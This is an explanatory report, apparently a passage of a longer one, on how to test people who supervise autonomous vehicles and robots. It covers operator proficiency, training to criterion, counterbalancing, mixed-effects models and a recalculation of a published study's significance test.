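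Uber's programme looks at least as demanding as the others, which suggests that adding entry requirements isn't enough. None of these rules sets a minimum level of performance for supervisors when the system fails without warning. California requires 50,000 miles of testing with a driver before cars can go driverless (500,000 for heavy vehicles), but it doesn't require a comparable amount of practice for the people supervising them.

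In an essay on remote help for driverless cars, the law professor Matthew Wansley wants regulators to uncover unreasonable risks before they cause harm, while letting companies choose how to manage them (abstract quoted in Solum, 2026, *Wansley on Backroom Drivers*). He proposes adversarial audits, simulated emergencies and emergency geofencing, which keeps vehicles out of a marked area. Training would help with only some of the risks he lists, which include delays on the communication link, surges in requests, and assistants who are tired or misunderstand the car's situation.

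Flexibility has other advantages. A software update can change how a car fails, so a syllabus written into law could soon be out of date. The company has the records of what goes wrong and can update its course within weeks. A fixed number of hours would also be a poor standard because hours are a weak guide to skill.

The case for fixed standards is that Uber, which had almost complete flexibility, seldom enforced its sensible policies and removed the second operator so that it could test more cars. A company competing with others has an incentive to make its own exam easy and its checks rare. Voluntary disclosure didn't solve this. When the NTSB finished its investigation, 16 companies had sent NHTSA a safety report, although 62 held permits to test in California alone, and the reports varied greatly in detail. The NTSB therefore wanted a uniform minimum that somebody outside the company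 would check.

These positions are compatible if the regulator sets the test and lets companies choose the training. It could require each supervisor to catch a set share of staged failures in a simulator, including some that trigger no alarm, and to leave the system alone when nothing is wrong. The regulator or an independent examiner would have to choose the failures and change them often, or companies would train people for the exam. Wansley's simulated emergencies would add a test of whether the whole operation copes with a surge.

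The Tempe operator would surely have watched the road during an exam, so even a good exam would not have caught her inattention. Catching such lapses takes checks during ordinary work. Airports do this with software that adds pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. A taxi company could similarly mix recorded requests with the live ones that its remote assistants answer. Staging a failure for a safety driver on a public road would be too dangerous, so the company has to rely on a camera and make sure somebody acts on what it records.

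## Who should the operators in a test be, and how well trained?

A test of a supervised robot also tests its supervisor. A jam delays the robot only briefly if the supervisor places a good waypoint within seconds, but it can ruin the mission if the supervisor takes five minutes to notice. Choosing the supervisors is therefore as much a part of designing the test as choosing the tunnels.

Nuclear regulators apply this idea to control rooms. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, 2021) describes the US safety review, which includes performance tests of a plant's hardware, software and staff as one system. The regulator, the NRC, wants these tests to support a defensible prediction of how the whole system will perform in operation. For military AI, the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) also treats the human as part of the system, and it requires testers to evaluate how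 well users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

### Testing only the best crews

Suppose novices catch 60% of a robot's failures and experts catch 90%. A company tests the robot with experts only and reports that supervisors catch 90% of failures. But 70% of the people who will do the job are novices. If novices and experts face failures equally often, the workforce will catch:

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 69%

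Out of 1,000 failures, supervisors will miss 310, about three times the 100 that the test led the company to expect.

Testing only experts can also hide a useful improvement. Suppose a new display raises the novices' rate to 75% and leaves the experts' at 90%. The workforce's rate would rise from 69% to 79.5%, but a test of experts alone would show no benefit. Testing the baggage-screening aid only on certified screeners would have missed how much it helped students.

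O'Hara and Wachtel, in *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, point out that highly trained operators can often make up for a poor design, but with a high workload. They recommend measuring workload and awareness as well as plant performance, which may look fine while the operators struggle. They also advise against testing only senior operators, only volunteers or only crews with a good reputation. Engineers and instructors are poor substitutes for operators, and people who helped design the system or took part in earlier evaluations shouldn't be test participants either.

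Experts are still useful early in development. If even they can't catch a certain failure, the company has to change the robot or its display, and it can find this out without recruiting anyone else.

### Choosing and grouping the operators

Testers can deal with differences in proficiency in several ways, and each answers a different question.

| Choice | Question it answers | What it can hide |
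|---|---|---|
| Sample people like the future workforce | How well will the system do in service? | Poor results in a small group |
| Set levels of proficiency and test each one | Whom does the system work for? | Results for people between the levels |
| Group operators by proficiency, then assign them to systems | Which system is better on average? | One system suiting novices and the other experts |
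| Measure proficiency beforehand and adjust for it | Which system would be better with equally proficient operators? | Errors in the measurement |
| Train everyone to criterion | How well does the system do with operators who meet a standard? | The time it took, and the people who never got there |

A sample that resembles the workforce gives the most direct forecast, but small random samples often don't resemble it. If a company draws ten operators at random from a workforce that is 70% novice, about 30% of the time it will get five or fewer novices, or nine or more. The expected result is 75% with five novices and 63% with nine. The company can avoid this variation by randomly drawing seven operators from the novices and three from the experts. However, three people are too few to show how well experts do, and the forecast goes out of date if the workforce changes. O'Hara and Wachtel give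 the example of a change in qualification requirements after testers have chosen their sample.

If the company instead tests six novices and six experts, it gets a separate rate for each group. Weighting the two rates by the actual mix of staff gives 69%, while the plain average of 75% doesn't reflect the company's workforce. If 70% of the staff are experts a few years later, the company can reweight the same results to get 81% without a new test, provided the system and the two groups' skills haven't changed.

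Testers need to define proficiency levels by performance before the test starts. Jiang and colleagues sorted their participants by self-report afterwards and had only five experienced people. Sorting by hours would put Hanna and Luis in the same group.

Grouping operators before assignment, which statisticians call blocking, matters most when each operator uses only one of the systems being compared. Suppose a company has eight novices and four experts, and randomly assigns six people to each of two equally good robots. In nearly half of such assignments, one robot gets three experts and the other gets one. Their expected results are 75% and 65%, a gap due entirely to the operators. In about 6% of assignments, one robot gets all four experts and the gap is 20 points. The tester can prevent both imbalances by separating the experts from the novices, then randomly assigning half of each group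 to each robot.

Testers who don't want to divide people into groups can give everyone a pretest and use the score as a covariate, a measurement that the analysis adjusts for. Suppose robot A's operators averaged 10 points higher on the pretest than robot B's, and that among people using the same robot, every 10 extra points on the pretest go with 5 extra points on the robot test. Robot A's operators should then average 5 points higher on the robot test even if the robots are equally good. If they average 8 points higher, testers can attribute only 3 of those points to the robot.

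This adjustment depends on how accurately the first test measures proficiency. With ten staged failures, someone who catches 75% in the long run will typically score about 14 points too high or too low, which is nearly half the gap between novices and experts in the example. A single adjustment also assumes that proficiency matters equally with both robots. Operators must take the test before they use either robot. Otherwise, a robot that helps people learn could raise their test scores, and the adjustment would remove some of that benefit from the robot's results.

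Training to criterion, in which each operator trains until they reach a set standard, makes the operators more alike instead of adjusting for their differences. Reichenbach and colleagues did something similar by admitting only students who could handle faults by hand. The time each person needs to reach the standard is also a useful result. If people take four hours on one robot and nine on another, an employer would want to know, even if they perform equally well afterwards.

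A short exam with unlimited retakes is a weak criterion for proficiency. Suppose operators must catch at least nine of ten staged failures to pass. An operator who catches 75% of failures in the long run has a 24% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 57% chance of passing within three attempts, even without improving. Testers should report how many people gave up or never passed, because an employer with the same applicants would have to replace them.

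The training criterion also has to match what the employer will require. If new staff will get a two-day course and no exam, a test with people who trained until they passed an exam will overestimate how well the robot does in service. O'Hara and Wachtel recommend giving test participants training very similar to what the real staff will get.

A company deciding whether to put a robot into service should probably combine these methods. It could recruit people like its future staff, give them the planned course, test them beforehand, and include enough of them at each level to report the levels separately. Training to criterion makes more sense if the employer will keep people off the job until they pass.

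### Learning during the test

Operators keep learning once the test has begun. In many tasks, each doubling of the number of trials cuts the time by a roughly constant percentage. If the percentage is 20% and the first trial takes 60 seconds, the time for trial n is:

T(n) = 60 × n^(log₂ 0.8) ≈ 60 × n^(−0.32)

If each doubling of the number of trials cuts an operator's time by 20%, an operator who takes 60 seconds on the first trial will take 48 on the second, 38.4 on the fourth and 30.7 on the eighth. If every operator tries robot A once and then robot B once, and the robots are equally easy to supervise, robot B will appear to take 20% less time because it always comes second.

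More trials don't solve this. If everyone does ten trials with robot A and then ten with robot B, the averages are about 38 and 25 seconds, so robot B now looks 34% faster.

The usual solution is counterbalancing, in which half of the operators start with each robot. In the version with one trial each, both robots then average 54 seconds, because half of the operators take 60 seconds with each robot and the other half take 48. Three systems can be used in six orders. Using only three of these (ABC, BCA and CAB) puts each system first, second and third equally often, but B comes straight after A in two of the orders and never straight after C. With all six orders, each system comes straight after each of the others equally often.

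Counterbalancing fails when learning carries over unequally between two systems. For example, practice with robot A might cut the time on robot B from 60 to 48 seconds, while practice with robot B cuts the time on robot A only to 57.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Operators who start with A | 60 s | 48 s |
| Operators who start with B | 57 s | 60 s |
| Average | 58.5 s | 54 s |

Robot B looks 4.5 seconds faster, although a beginner needs 60 seconds with either.

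In tests of supervision, people who have seen one machine fail may watch the next one more closely. Reichenbach and colleagues found that even one early failure can have this effect for a whole session. An operator who moves from an unreliable robot to a reliable one may therefore supervise differently from someone who moves the other way. A break between the two robots may not be enough, since such effects can last a week. The safest comparison uses only the first robot each person supervised, or gives each person only one robot. Both approaches need more operators because they don't compare the same person's supervision of different robots.

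Testers can also let people practise until their performance levels off. On the curve above, the first two trials differ by 12 seconds, but after 16 practice trials the next two differ by only 0.4 seconds. The curve never becomes flat, so testers need a stopping rule set in advance. If they stop when the average of five trials is within 5% of the average of the previous five, practice will take about 40 trials. By then the operators are no longer like new staff, and testers can't measure how hard the robot is to learn.

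Other aspects of operators' performance can still be changing after their speed levels off. Operators may get faster at placing waypoints while complacency makes them worse at noticing jams. They may also learn that the test includes a failure every few minutes and watch more closely than they would at work.

The order of the scenarios matters for the same reasons. O'Hara and Wachtel advise testers not to put the easy ones first every time. If there are too many scenarios for each crew to do, every crew should get a balanced selection. Otherwise a crew that happens to get the easy ones will look better than it is.

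### What US defence guidance recommends

US law defines operational testing as field testing to find out whether military equipment is effective and suitable for combat use "by typical military users", according to the statute as published by GovInfo. *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance 3.0*, planning guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), also counted typical operators and maintainers among realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) replaced a later version of the planning guidebook, but the statute's definition doesn't depend on the guidebook.

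Typical operators are harder to identify when the system is new. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the lack of existing operators to learn from as one problem in testing people and autonomous systems together. An experienced drone pilot may be a typical military user but still a novice at supervising a drone that flies itself.

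The guidebook's section on human performance standards recommends proficiency standards for operators and continuous checks of their skills. However, it uses these standards mainly as a benchmark that the machine should match or beat, rather than to find out how much the results depend on who is supervising. The Department of Defense acknowledges that suitable standards may not exist for some systems, and the tools for this part of the guidebook are still "in development".

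The guidebook's advice on testing people and machines as a team is more relevant to testers of supervised systems. It recommends that they go beyond questionnaires, measure all three levels of awareness, and account for stress, workload and fatigue. If a person monitors the system, testers should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds well. The guidebook also recommends designed experiments, in which testers vary several factors according to a plan. Operator proficiency could be one of those factors, like weather or terrain.

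*DoD Manual 5000.101* is binding, unlike the guidebook, but its own procedures don't include a rule for choosing or training test operators. It refers to a broader instruction, DoDI 5000.98, for general test procedures. As issued in December 2024, the manual also doesn't apply to generative AI, so it doesn't cover software agents built on language models.

Research institutes that advise the government agree that testers should evaluate the human and the machine together. In *Should you Rely on That AI?*, its report on a January 2021 workshop, the University of Maryland institute ARLIS recommends matching the conditions of the test to those of use, and basing test cases on how both novices and trained experts make decisions. A test with only one of these groups couldn't do the latter well. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) suggests borrowing methods from behavioural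 science and sports statistics. Sports statisticians face a similar problem when they work out how much of a team's result is due to each player.

### Eighteen people at Cranfield

Researchers often recruit operators who are close at hand. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the operators were 18 volunteers aged 24 to 35, all postgraduate students or research staff at Cranfield University. They monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles closed in. They used camera views on screens, a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was, or both. After each trial they reported the hazards and rated their awareness and workload.

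The participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with the screens alone, and their workload was about the same. The sample is reasonable for a first comparison of interfaces, but it can't show how well professional supervisors would do with the vest.

Four of the 18 participants had used the simulation software before. Wang and colleagues kept them in because they didn't expect this experience to matter in a task that involved observing and reporting rather than manual control. That reasoning is doubtful, because observing is also a skill, and someone who knows the simulator may know better where to look. Everybody used all three interfaces, so these four couldn't make one interface look better just by being more skilled overall. But they may have gained less from the vest than people who were new to the screens, and an average across all participants wouldn't show that difference.

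The training is a bigger concern. The experimenter explained the screens, then had participants practise recognising the vest's signals for 8 to 10 minutes and corrected their mistakes. Practice ended when participants said they were confident, with no formal accuracy criterion. The novices in the tunnel study showed that confidence is a poor substitute for one. The training may also have favoured the vest, because participants practised with its signals but only had the screen layout explained to them.

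Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the missing criterion may have mattered in the drone trials. The vest had eight signals for the car, all on the back, but 14 for the drone, some of which combined a vibration on the back with one on the front to show height. Participants who hadn't fully learned these would have known less about the hazards around the drone. But this can't fully explain why they rated their awareness lower for the drone than for the car, because the gap was 5.3 points with the screens alone, when nobody needed the vest, and only 2.2 points with the vest alone.

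The researchers counterbalanced the interfaces, so that each came first for a third of the participants, but the order of the car and the drone depended on scheduling. Practice with the first vehicle would have helped participants with the second, so the true gap between the vehicles could be larger than the measured one if more people started with the car, or smaller if more started with the drone.

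Most of this would have been easy to fix. Eighteen participants are enough to assign three to each of the six interface orders, and half could have started with the drone. Before the first trial, a short exam on the vest's signals and similar practice on the screens would have shown whether everyone had learned to use both.

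## How should results be analysed when operators differ?

Differences between operators can be large enough to hide the effect a test is meant to measure. *Smooth Operator* (2026) compares four algorithms that translate a person's hand movements into those of a robot hand. Completion times, workload ratings and success rates varied widely between operators, and the researchers warn that such differences can easily mask how well the algorithms perform. They attribute this to a small sample and a large gap in skill between operators. Tests of supervision often have the same two problems.

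### Splitting a result into parts

Statisticians deal with this by fitting a mixed model, which treats every result as a sum of parts. For a test of supervised robots, the sum could be:

result = average + system + proficiency + system-by-proficiency + operator + scenario + operator-by-scenario + error

In symbols:

y = μ + αₛ + βₚ + γₛₚ + uᵢ + vⱼ + wᵢⱼ + ε

Suppose the result is the number of seconds a supervisor takes to notice a jam, and testers compare robots A and B with equal numbers of novices and experts. Hanna, whose pretest score put her among the experts, takes 24 seconds to notice that robot B is stuck in a narrow passage. Her 24 seconds might break down like this:

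| Term | Meaning | Hanna's run |
|---|---|---|
| Average (μ) | Mean over both robots and both levels of proficiency | 30 s |
| System (αₛ) | How much faster or slower people are with this robot | −3 s |
| Proficiency (βₚ) | How much faster or slower people at this level are | −5 s |
| System-by-proficiency (γₛₚ) | Extra effect of this robot on people at this level | +2 s |
| Operator (uᵢ) | How this person differs from others at the same level | −4 s |
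| Scenario (vⱼ) | How hard this scenario is | +6 s |
| Operator-by-scenario (wᵢⱼ) | How well this scenario suits this person | −3 s |
| Error (ε) | Everything else, such as a lucky glance | +1 s |

The first four terms are fixed effects, because the testers want to know these particular values. The operator and scenario terms are random effects. The company will employ many people besides Hanna, so her own −4 seconds matters less than how widely such values vary, which the model estimates as the operator variance. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain that calling participants random means regarding them as a sample of the people who might have taken part, even if the testers didn't select them at random. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) makes the same point about scenarios,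 which can be random effects simply because the researcher could have chosen others.

If Hanna meets the narrow passage only once, nobody can separate her −3 seconds for that scenario from the 1 second of error. To separate them, she would have to repeat the scenario several times, and she may start to remember it. Many tests therefore leave the two combined. If each operator uses both robots, the model also needs an operator-by-system term, because some people will gain more from robot B than others at the same level.

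Defence testers already use this method for other kinds of variation. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes an example from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. Testers measure how accurately a drone's radar locates ships on six days over a month. Because the sea and the weather change from day to day, errors on the same day resemble each other, so the model gives each day its own random effect. Such a model can instead give each operator a random effect, because two runs by Hanna also resemble each other more than a run by Hanna and one by Luis do.

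### Yes-or-no outcomes

Whether a supervisor intervened is a yes-or-no outcome, and adding up effects on a probability could produce a prediction of 110%. The usual solution is a logistic model, which applies the sum to the logarithm of the odds. With π as the probability of intervening:

log(π / (1 − π)) = μ + αₛ + βₚ + γₛₚ + uᵢ + vⱼ + wᵢⱼ

A model of this type has no separate error term, because the randomness is in whether a probability of, say, 0.8 produces a yes or a no. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses one to model whether people changed their minds about an AI's answer after doing a task. It includes a random effect for each person and lets the effects of personal traits differ between experimental conditions, just as a system-by-proficiency term lets the effect of proficiency differ between systems.

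For supervisors, the model should also include whether an intervention was needed, and let its effect vary between operators. Each operator then gets one estimate that corresponds roughly to c, their willingness to step in, and another that corresponds roughly to d′, their ability to tell when they should.

Log odds are awkward to interpret, so testers should convert the results back to percentages. Suppose a new display doubles everyone's odds of catching a failure. Novices go from 60% to 75%, and experts go from 90% to about 95%. The model has no system-by-proficiency effect on the log-odds scale, yet novices gain about three times as many percentage points as experts. An employer who wants to know how many failures the display will prevent needs the percentages.

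### More operators or more trials?

Testers with a limited budget can recruit more people or get more runs from each one. For n operators who do m trials each, and leaving differences between scenarios aside for the moment, the uncertainty in the overall average is:

variance of the mean = operator variance / n + error variance / (n × m)

Extra trials per person reduce only the second part. If both variances are 1, the formula gives:

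| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | Variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 0.175 |
| 24 | 5 | 120 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.167 |

The variance from 120 trials is less than a third as large when they are split among 24 operators instead of six. Even 12 operators doing one trial each give a slightly lower variance than six doing 20 each, with a tenth of the trials. With six operators, the variance cannot fall below 0.167 however many trials they do, because extra trials only provide more information about the same six people.

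More trials per person do help when each person's results vary widely from trial to trial. In *Power contours*, Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019) reanalysed data from eight kinds of psychology and neuroscience experiment, and in every one the variance was larger within people than between them. In a reaction-time experiment it was about 14 times as large. Researchers could have had an 80% chance of detecting the effect in that experiment with more than 20 people doing fewer than 10 trials each, or with eight people doing more than 50 each. But a reaction-time trial takes a second or two, whereas a supervisor may need to watch a robot for several minutes before anything goes wrong.

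Recruiting and training an operator also costs more than running another trial. If an operator costs C and each trial costs c, the most efficient number of trials per operator is:

m = √[(C / c) × (error variance / operator variance)]

If the variance between operators equals the variance between trials by the same operator, and each operator costs as much as 25 trials, the best choice is five trials per operator. The same budget would cover 24 operators doing five trials each or 16 doing 20 each, but the variance of the mean result would be 0.05 with 24 operators and 0.066 with 16. If each operator costs as much as 100 trials, perhaps because each needs a week's course, the best number rises to 10 trials per operator.

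If every operator uses both of the robots being compared, Hanna's 4-second advantage over her peers applies to both and cancels out of the difference. Suppose both variances are still 1 and the budget is still 120 trials. If a different group of 12 operators uses each robot, the variance of the difference is 0.2. If the same 12 operators each do five trials on each robot, the variance is 0.033 when everyone gains equally from the better robot, and 0.075 when the gains vary between people with a variance of 0.5. This reduction in variance is the main reason to accept the risk that practice with one robot will affect performance on the other.

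Another way to reduce operator variance is to recruit very similar people. Judd and colleagues point out that this makes a real difference easier to detect but limits the conclusion to people like those recruited.

### Scenarios are a sample too

Recruiting more operators can't make up for having too few scenarios. If robot B happens to suit the four tunnels in the test, testing a thousand operators will show only that it is better in those four tunnels. An analysis that ignores variation between scenarios becomes more misleading as the number of operators grows. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* cites evidence that the false-positive rate can approach 100%.

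Suppose testers use eight scenarios, four for each robot, and differences between scenarios account for 30% of the variance. By Judd and colleagues' formula, the test then has only about a 20% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the robots (half a standard deviation), even with an unlimited number of operators. With 32 scenarios, the chance rises to about 70%. Using the same scenarios for both robots helps a lot, because the general difficulty of a scenario then cancels out, just as Hanna's speed does.

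Different operators can face different scenarios. If 30 people do 15 runs each, the testers can split them into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 scenarios. The test then covers 45 scenarios instead of 15, and each person still does only 15 runs.

With only three or four scenarios, the variance between them is almost impossible to estimate. It is better to treat the scenarios as fixed and say that the conclusions cover only those. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for tests of language models, separating a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Among the 22 models NIST analysed, a pair of models could differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The same concern applies to the eight encounters in the Norwegian ship study, since a different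 fjord might have produced a different ranking of the officers.

### The tunnel timing result, recalculated

Jiang and colleagues' finding that novices stepped in earlier than other participants illustrates why the operator term matters. They had 108 intervention times, from 27 people in four tunnels, and their test of expertise gave F = 5.35 (p = 0.006). F is the variation between groups divided by the variation expected from chance, so a larger F is stronger evidence of a real difference.

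The problem is in the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information available for estimating chance variation. Jiang and colleagues described their analysis as mixed-design but tested expertise with 96 degrees of freedom for error. That is the 108 recorded times minus 12 averages, one for each of the three groups in each of the four tunnels. It would be correct if 108 different people had each supervised one tunnel.

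*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the same mistake with rats. Researchers test ten rats on each of three days and analyse the 30 results as if they came from 30 rats. They use 28 degrees of freedom and get a p-value of 0.045, but with the correct 8 degrees of freedom it is 0.069. In a worse case, with two groups of ten results and a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same group, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 37% of the time.

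Expertise is a property of a person, not of a run. Jiang and colleagues had 27 people in three groups, so the right test has 27 − 3 = 24 degrees of freedom for error. It also needs a different estimate of chance variation. Let σ² be the variance of intervention times within a group and tunnel, and let r be the correlation between two times from the same person. The published test divides by an estimate of σ². The right test divides by the variation between people, which for four runs per person is σ²(1 + 3r). Therefore:

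corrected F ≈ 5.35 / (1 + 3r)

With 2 and 24 degrees of freedom, F has to reach 3.40 to be significant at the 5% level. The corrected value falls below this once r exceeds about 0.19.

| Correlation between one person's times (r) | Corrected F | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.35 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 4.12 | 0.029 |
| 0.2 | 3.34 | 0.052 |
| 0.35 | 2.61 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 0.140 |

Jiang and colleagues don't report r, but a correlation above 0.19 is quite plausible, since some people are more patient than others. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* gives a rough idea of its size. Drivers in a simulator supervised a car that sometimes began to drift without warning, and took over when they noticed. About 35% of the variability in how much time they had left before leaving the lane came from differences between drivers, and 61% from differences within the same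 driver. If r were also about 0.35 for the tunnel times, the p-value would be about 0.09. But catching a drifting car within seconds is very different from deciding when to help a robot, so r in the tunnels could be well above or below 0.35.

The recalculation also assumes that any two of a person's times correlate equally, whichever tunnels they come from, and that the printed F is correct. The sums of squares in the same table imply a slightly higher F of 5.63, which would raise the threshold for r from 0.19 to 0.22. The table's other two outcomes, waypoint position and area covered, have much larger inconsistencies, so correcting those results from the table would be pointless. For area covered, the printed sums imply an F of about 0.25 for the difference between tunnels, while the table gives 38.42.

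So novices may well step in earlier, but the published test doesn't show that they do. The same mistake makes the evidence for differences between tunnels look weaker than it is. Everyone supervised all four tunnels, so a person's general patience cancels out of that comparison, and the correct F is about 14.6 / (1 − r) instead of 14.6. Only the raw data could settle the question about expertise. Jiang and colleagues could average each person's four times and compare the 27 averages between the three groups, which would take minutes.

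### When proficiency scores are noisy

A mixed model can also understate the effect of proficiency if the testers measured proficiency badly. Morgan, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Reflection on modern methods*, give the formula for a simple linear relationship:

observed slope = true slope × reliability

reliability = true variance / (true variance + measurement variance)

If half the operators in a workforce catch 60% of failures in the long run and the other half catch 90%, a pretest with ten staged failures has a reliability of about 0.58. Suppose operators notice jams 5 seconds sooner for every 10 points by which their true catch rate is higher. The analysis will then find a difference of only about 2.9 seconds for every 10 points on the pretest. With 40 staged failures, reliability rises to about 0.85 and the estimate to about 4.2 seconds. The shrinkage is approximately the same in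 a logistic model as long as the effect or the measurement error is fairly small, according to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*.

Researchers often use a short pretest to measure skill. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), 66 people solved two puzzles without help and then five more under one of three conditions. The researchers included each person's average on the first two in their analysis as a measure of skill. This is better than ignoring skill, but two puzzles can't measure it precisely, so skill probably had a larger effect than the study estimated.

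Sorting people by self-reported expertise has a similar effect. If one in five people in each group belongs in the other, a true gap of 30 percentage points between novices and experts shrinks to 18. The tunnel study sorted people this way, so it may have understated the effect of expertise even though its significance test overstated the evidence for it.

If the testers assigned operators at random, a noisy pretest makes the adjustment for proficiency less useful but does little harm to the comparison between robots. It can bias the comparison if the groups already existed, for example because robot A's operators all work at one mine and robot B's at another. Suppose robot A's operators are 10 points more proficient than robot B's, which should raise their main test scores by 5 points. An analysis based on the ten-failure pretest will subtract only about 2.9 points and wrongly attribute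 the other 2.1 to the robot itself.

Testers can correct for the shrinkage by measuring some people twice, using the two scores to estimate the pretest's reliability, and dividing the observed slope by that reliability. But by Morgan and colleagues' figures, estimating the correction to within 20% for a pretest as unreliable as the ten-failure one takes about 120 people, far more than most tests of supervision recruit. For a small study, a longer pretest is a better use of the money.

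### When a system suits some operators better

In the example with Hanna, novices notice jams in an average of 40 seconds with robot A and 30 with robot B, while experts take 26 and 24. Robot B is 6 seconds faster on average, but it saves novices 10 seconds and experts only 2. If robot B costs more, a company with mostly expert staff may be right not to buy it. The aid in the X-ray study, which helped students more than screeners, seems to have worked similarly.

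The system-by-proficiency term is often the most important finding because an employer can use it to see which operators will benefit from a system. It may also point to a cheaper alternative. If robot B helps only novices, training them might achieve as much as replacing the robot. Two systems can even rank differently for novices and experts, for instance when a crowded display gives experts the information they need but confuses novices.

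The difference between novices' and experts' gains is also hard to estimate, because with equal groups its standard error is twice that of the average gain. Detecting a difference as large as the average gain therefore takes four times as many operators, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many. In the example, the difference is 8 seconds and the average gain is 6, so testers would need a little over twice as many operators to detect the difference as to detect the average. Noise in the pretest also shrinks the estimated difference, which raises the number further. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says researchers have to plan for precision in estimating such effects.

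To find out whether a system helps novices more than experts, testers have to estimate the difference between the two groups' gains and give its margin of error. Testers often test each group separately instead, and conclude that the system helps novices but not experts because only the novices' result is significant. But if robot B saves novices 10 seconds and experts 6 seconds, each with a margin of error of 8, only the novices' result is significant, even though the two gains could easily be equal.

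### What to report

A tester should report results separately for each level of proficiency, with margins of error and the number of people tested at each level. If the expert result comes from only five people, a wide margin lets readers see that they shouldn't rely on it.

The report should also include the operator variance, preferably as a standard deviation in ordinary units such as seconds. Suppose 24 operators do five trials each with one robot and take 30 seconds on average, and the standard deviation is 8 seconds both between operators and between one person's trials. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 26 to 34 seconds, but a newly hired supervisor's long-run average could be anywhere from about 13 to 47 seconds. If the robot is damaged after 40 seconds, the second range matters more because it shows that a new supervisor could be too slow on average. *Predicting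 takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* reports both kinds of interval. A memory task delayed drivers' takeovers by about 0.1 seconds on average, which looked small compared with the predicted spread among new drivers.

A small test gives an uncertain estimate of the variance between operators. Even with no noise in the individual trials, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate with six operators, and from 0.8 to 1.4 times with 24.

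The most useful figure for an employer is the predicted result for the people who will do the job. If 70% of them will be novices, the predicted average time in the example is 35.8 seconds with robot A (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 26) and 28.2 seconds with robot B (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 24). Robot B would then save 7.6 seconds, compared with 6 seconds in the test, which had equal numbers of novices and experts.

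For yes-or-no outcomes, testers must convert log-odds to percentages before averaging over operators. If the typical expert catches 90% of failures and experts vary with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, experts will catch about 87% on average, because the weaker ones fall further below 90% than the stronger ones can rise above it.

Readers also need to know who and what the conclusions cover. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state the population, task, setting and system version to which their findings apply, and treat a single study as evidence about that combination only. For a supervised robot, this means reporting the software version, how the operators were trained and how the testers chose the scenarios.

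Lazic recommends that every paper give its sample size, degrees of freedom, test statistic and exact p-value. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, 12% of papers had treated repeated measurements as independent, and another 36% gave too little information for Lazic to tell whether they had. Readers can spot the problem with Jiang and colleagues' timing result, and work out how much it might matter, only because Jiang and colleagues reported their degrees of freedom.
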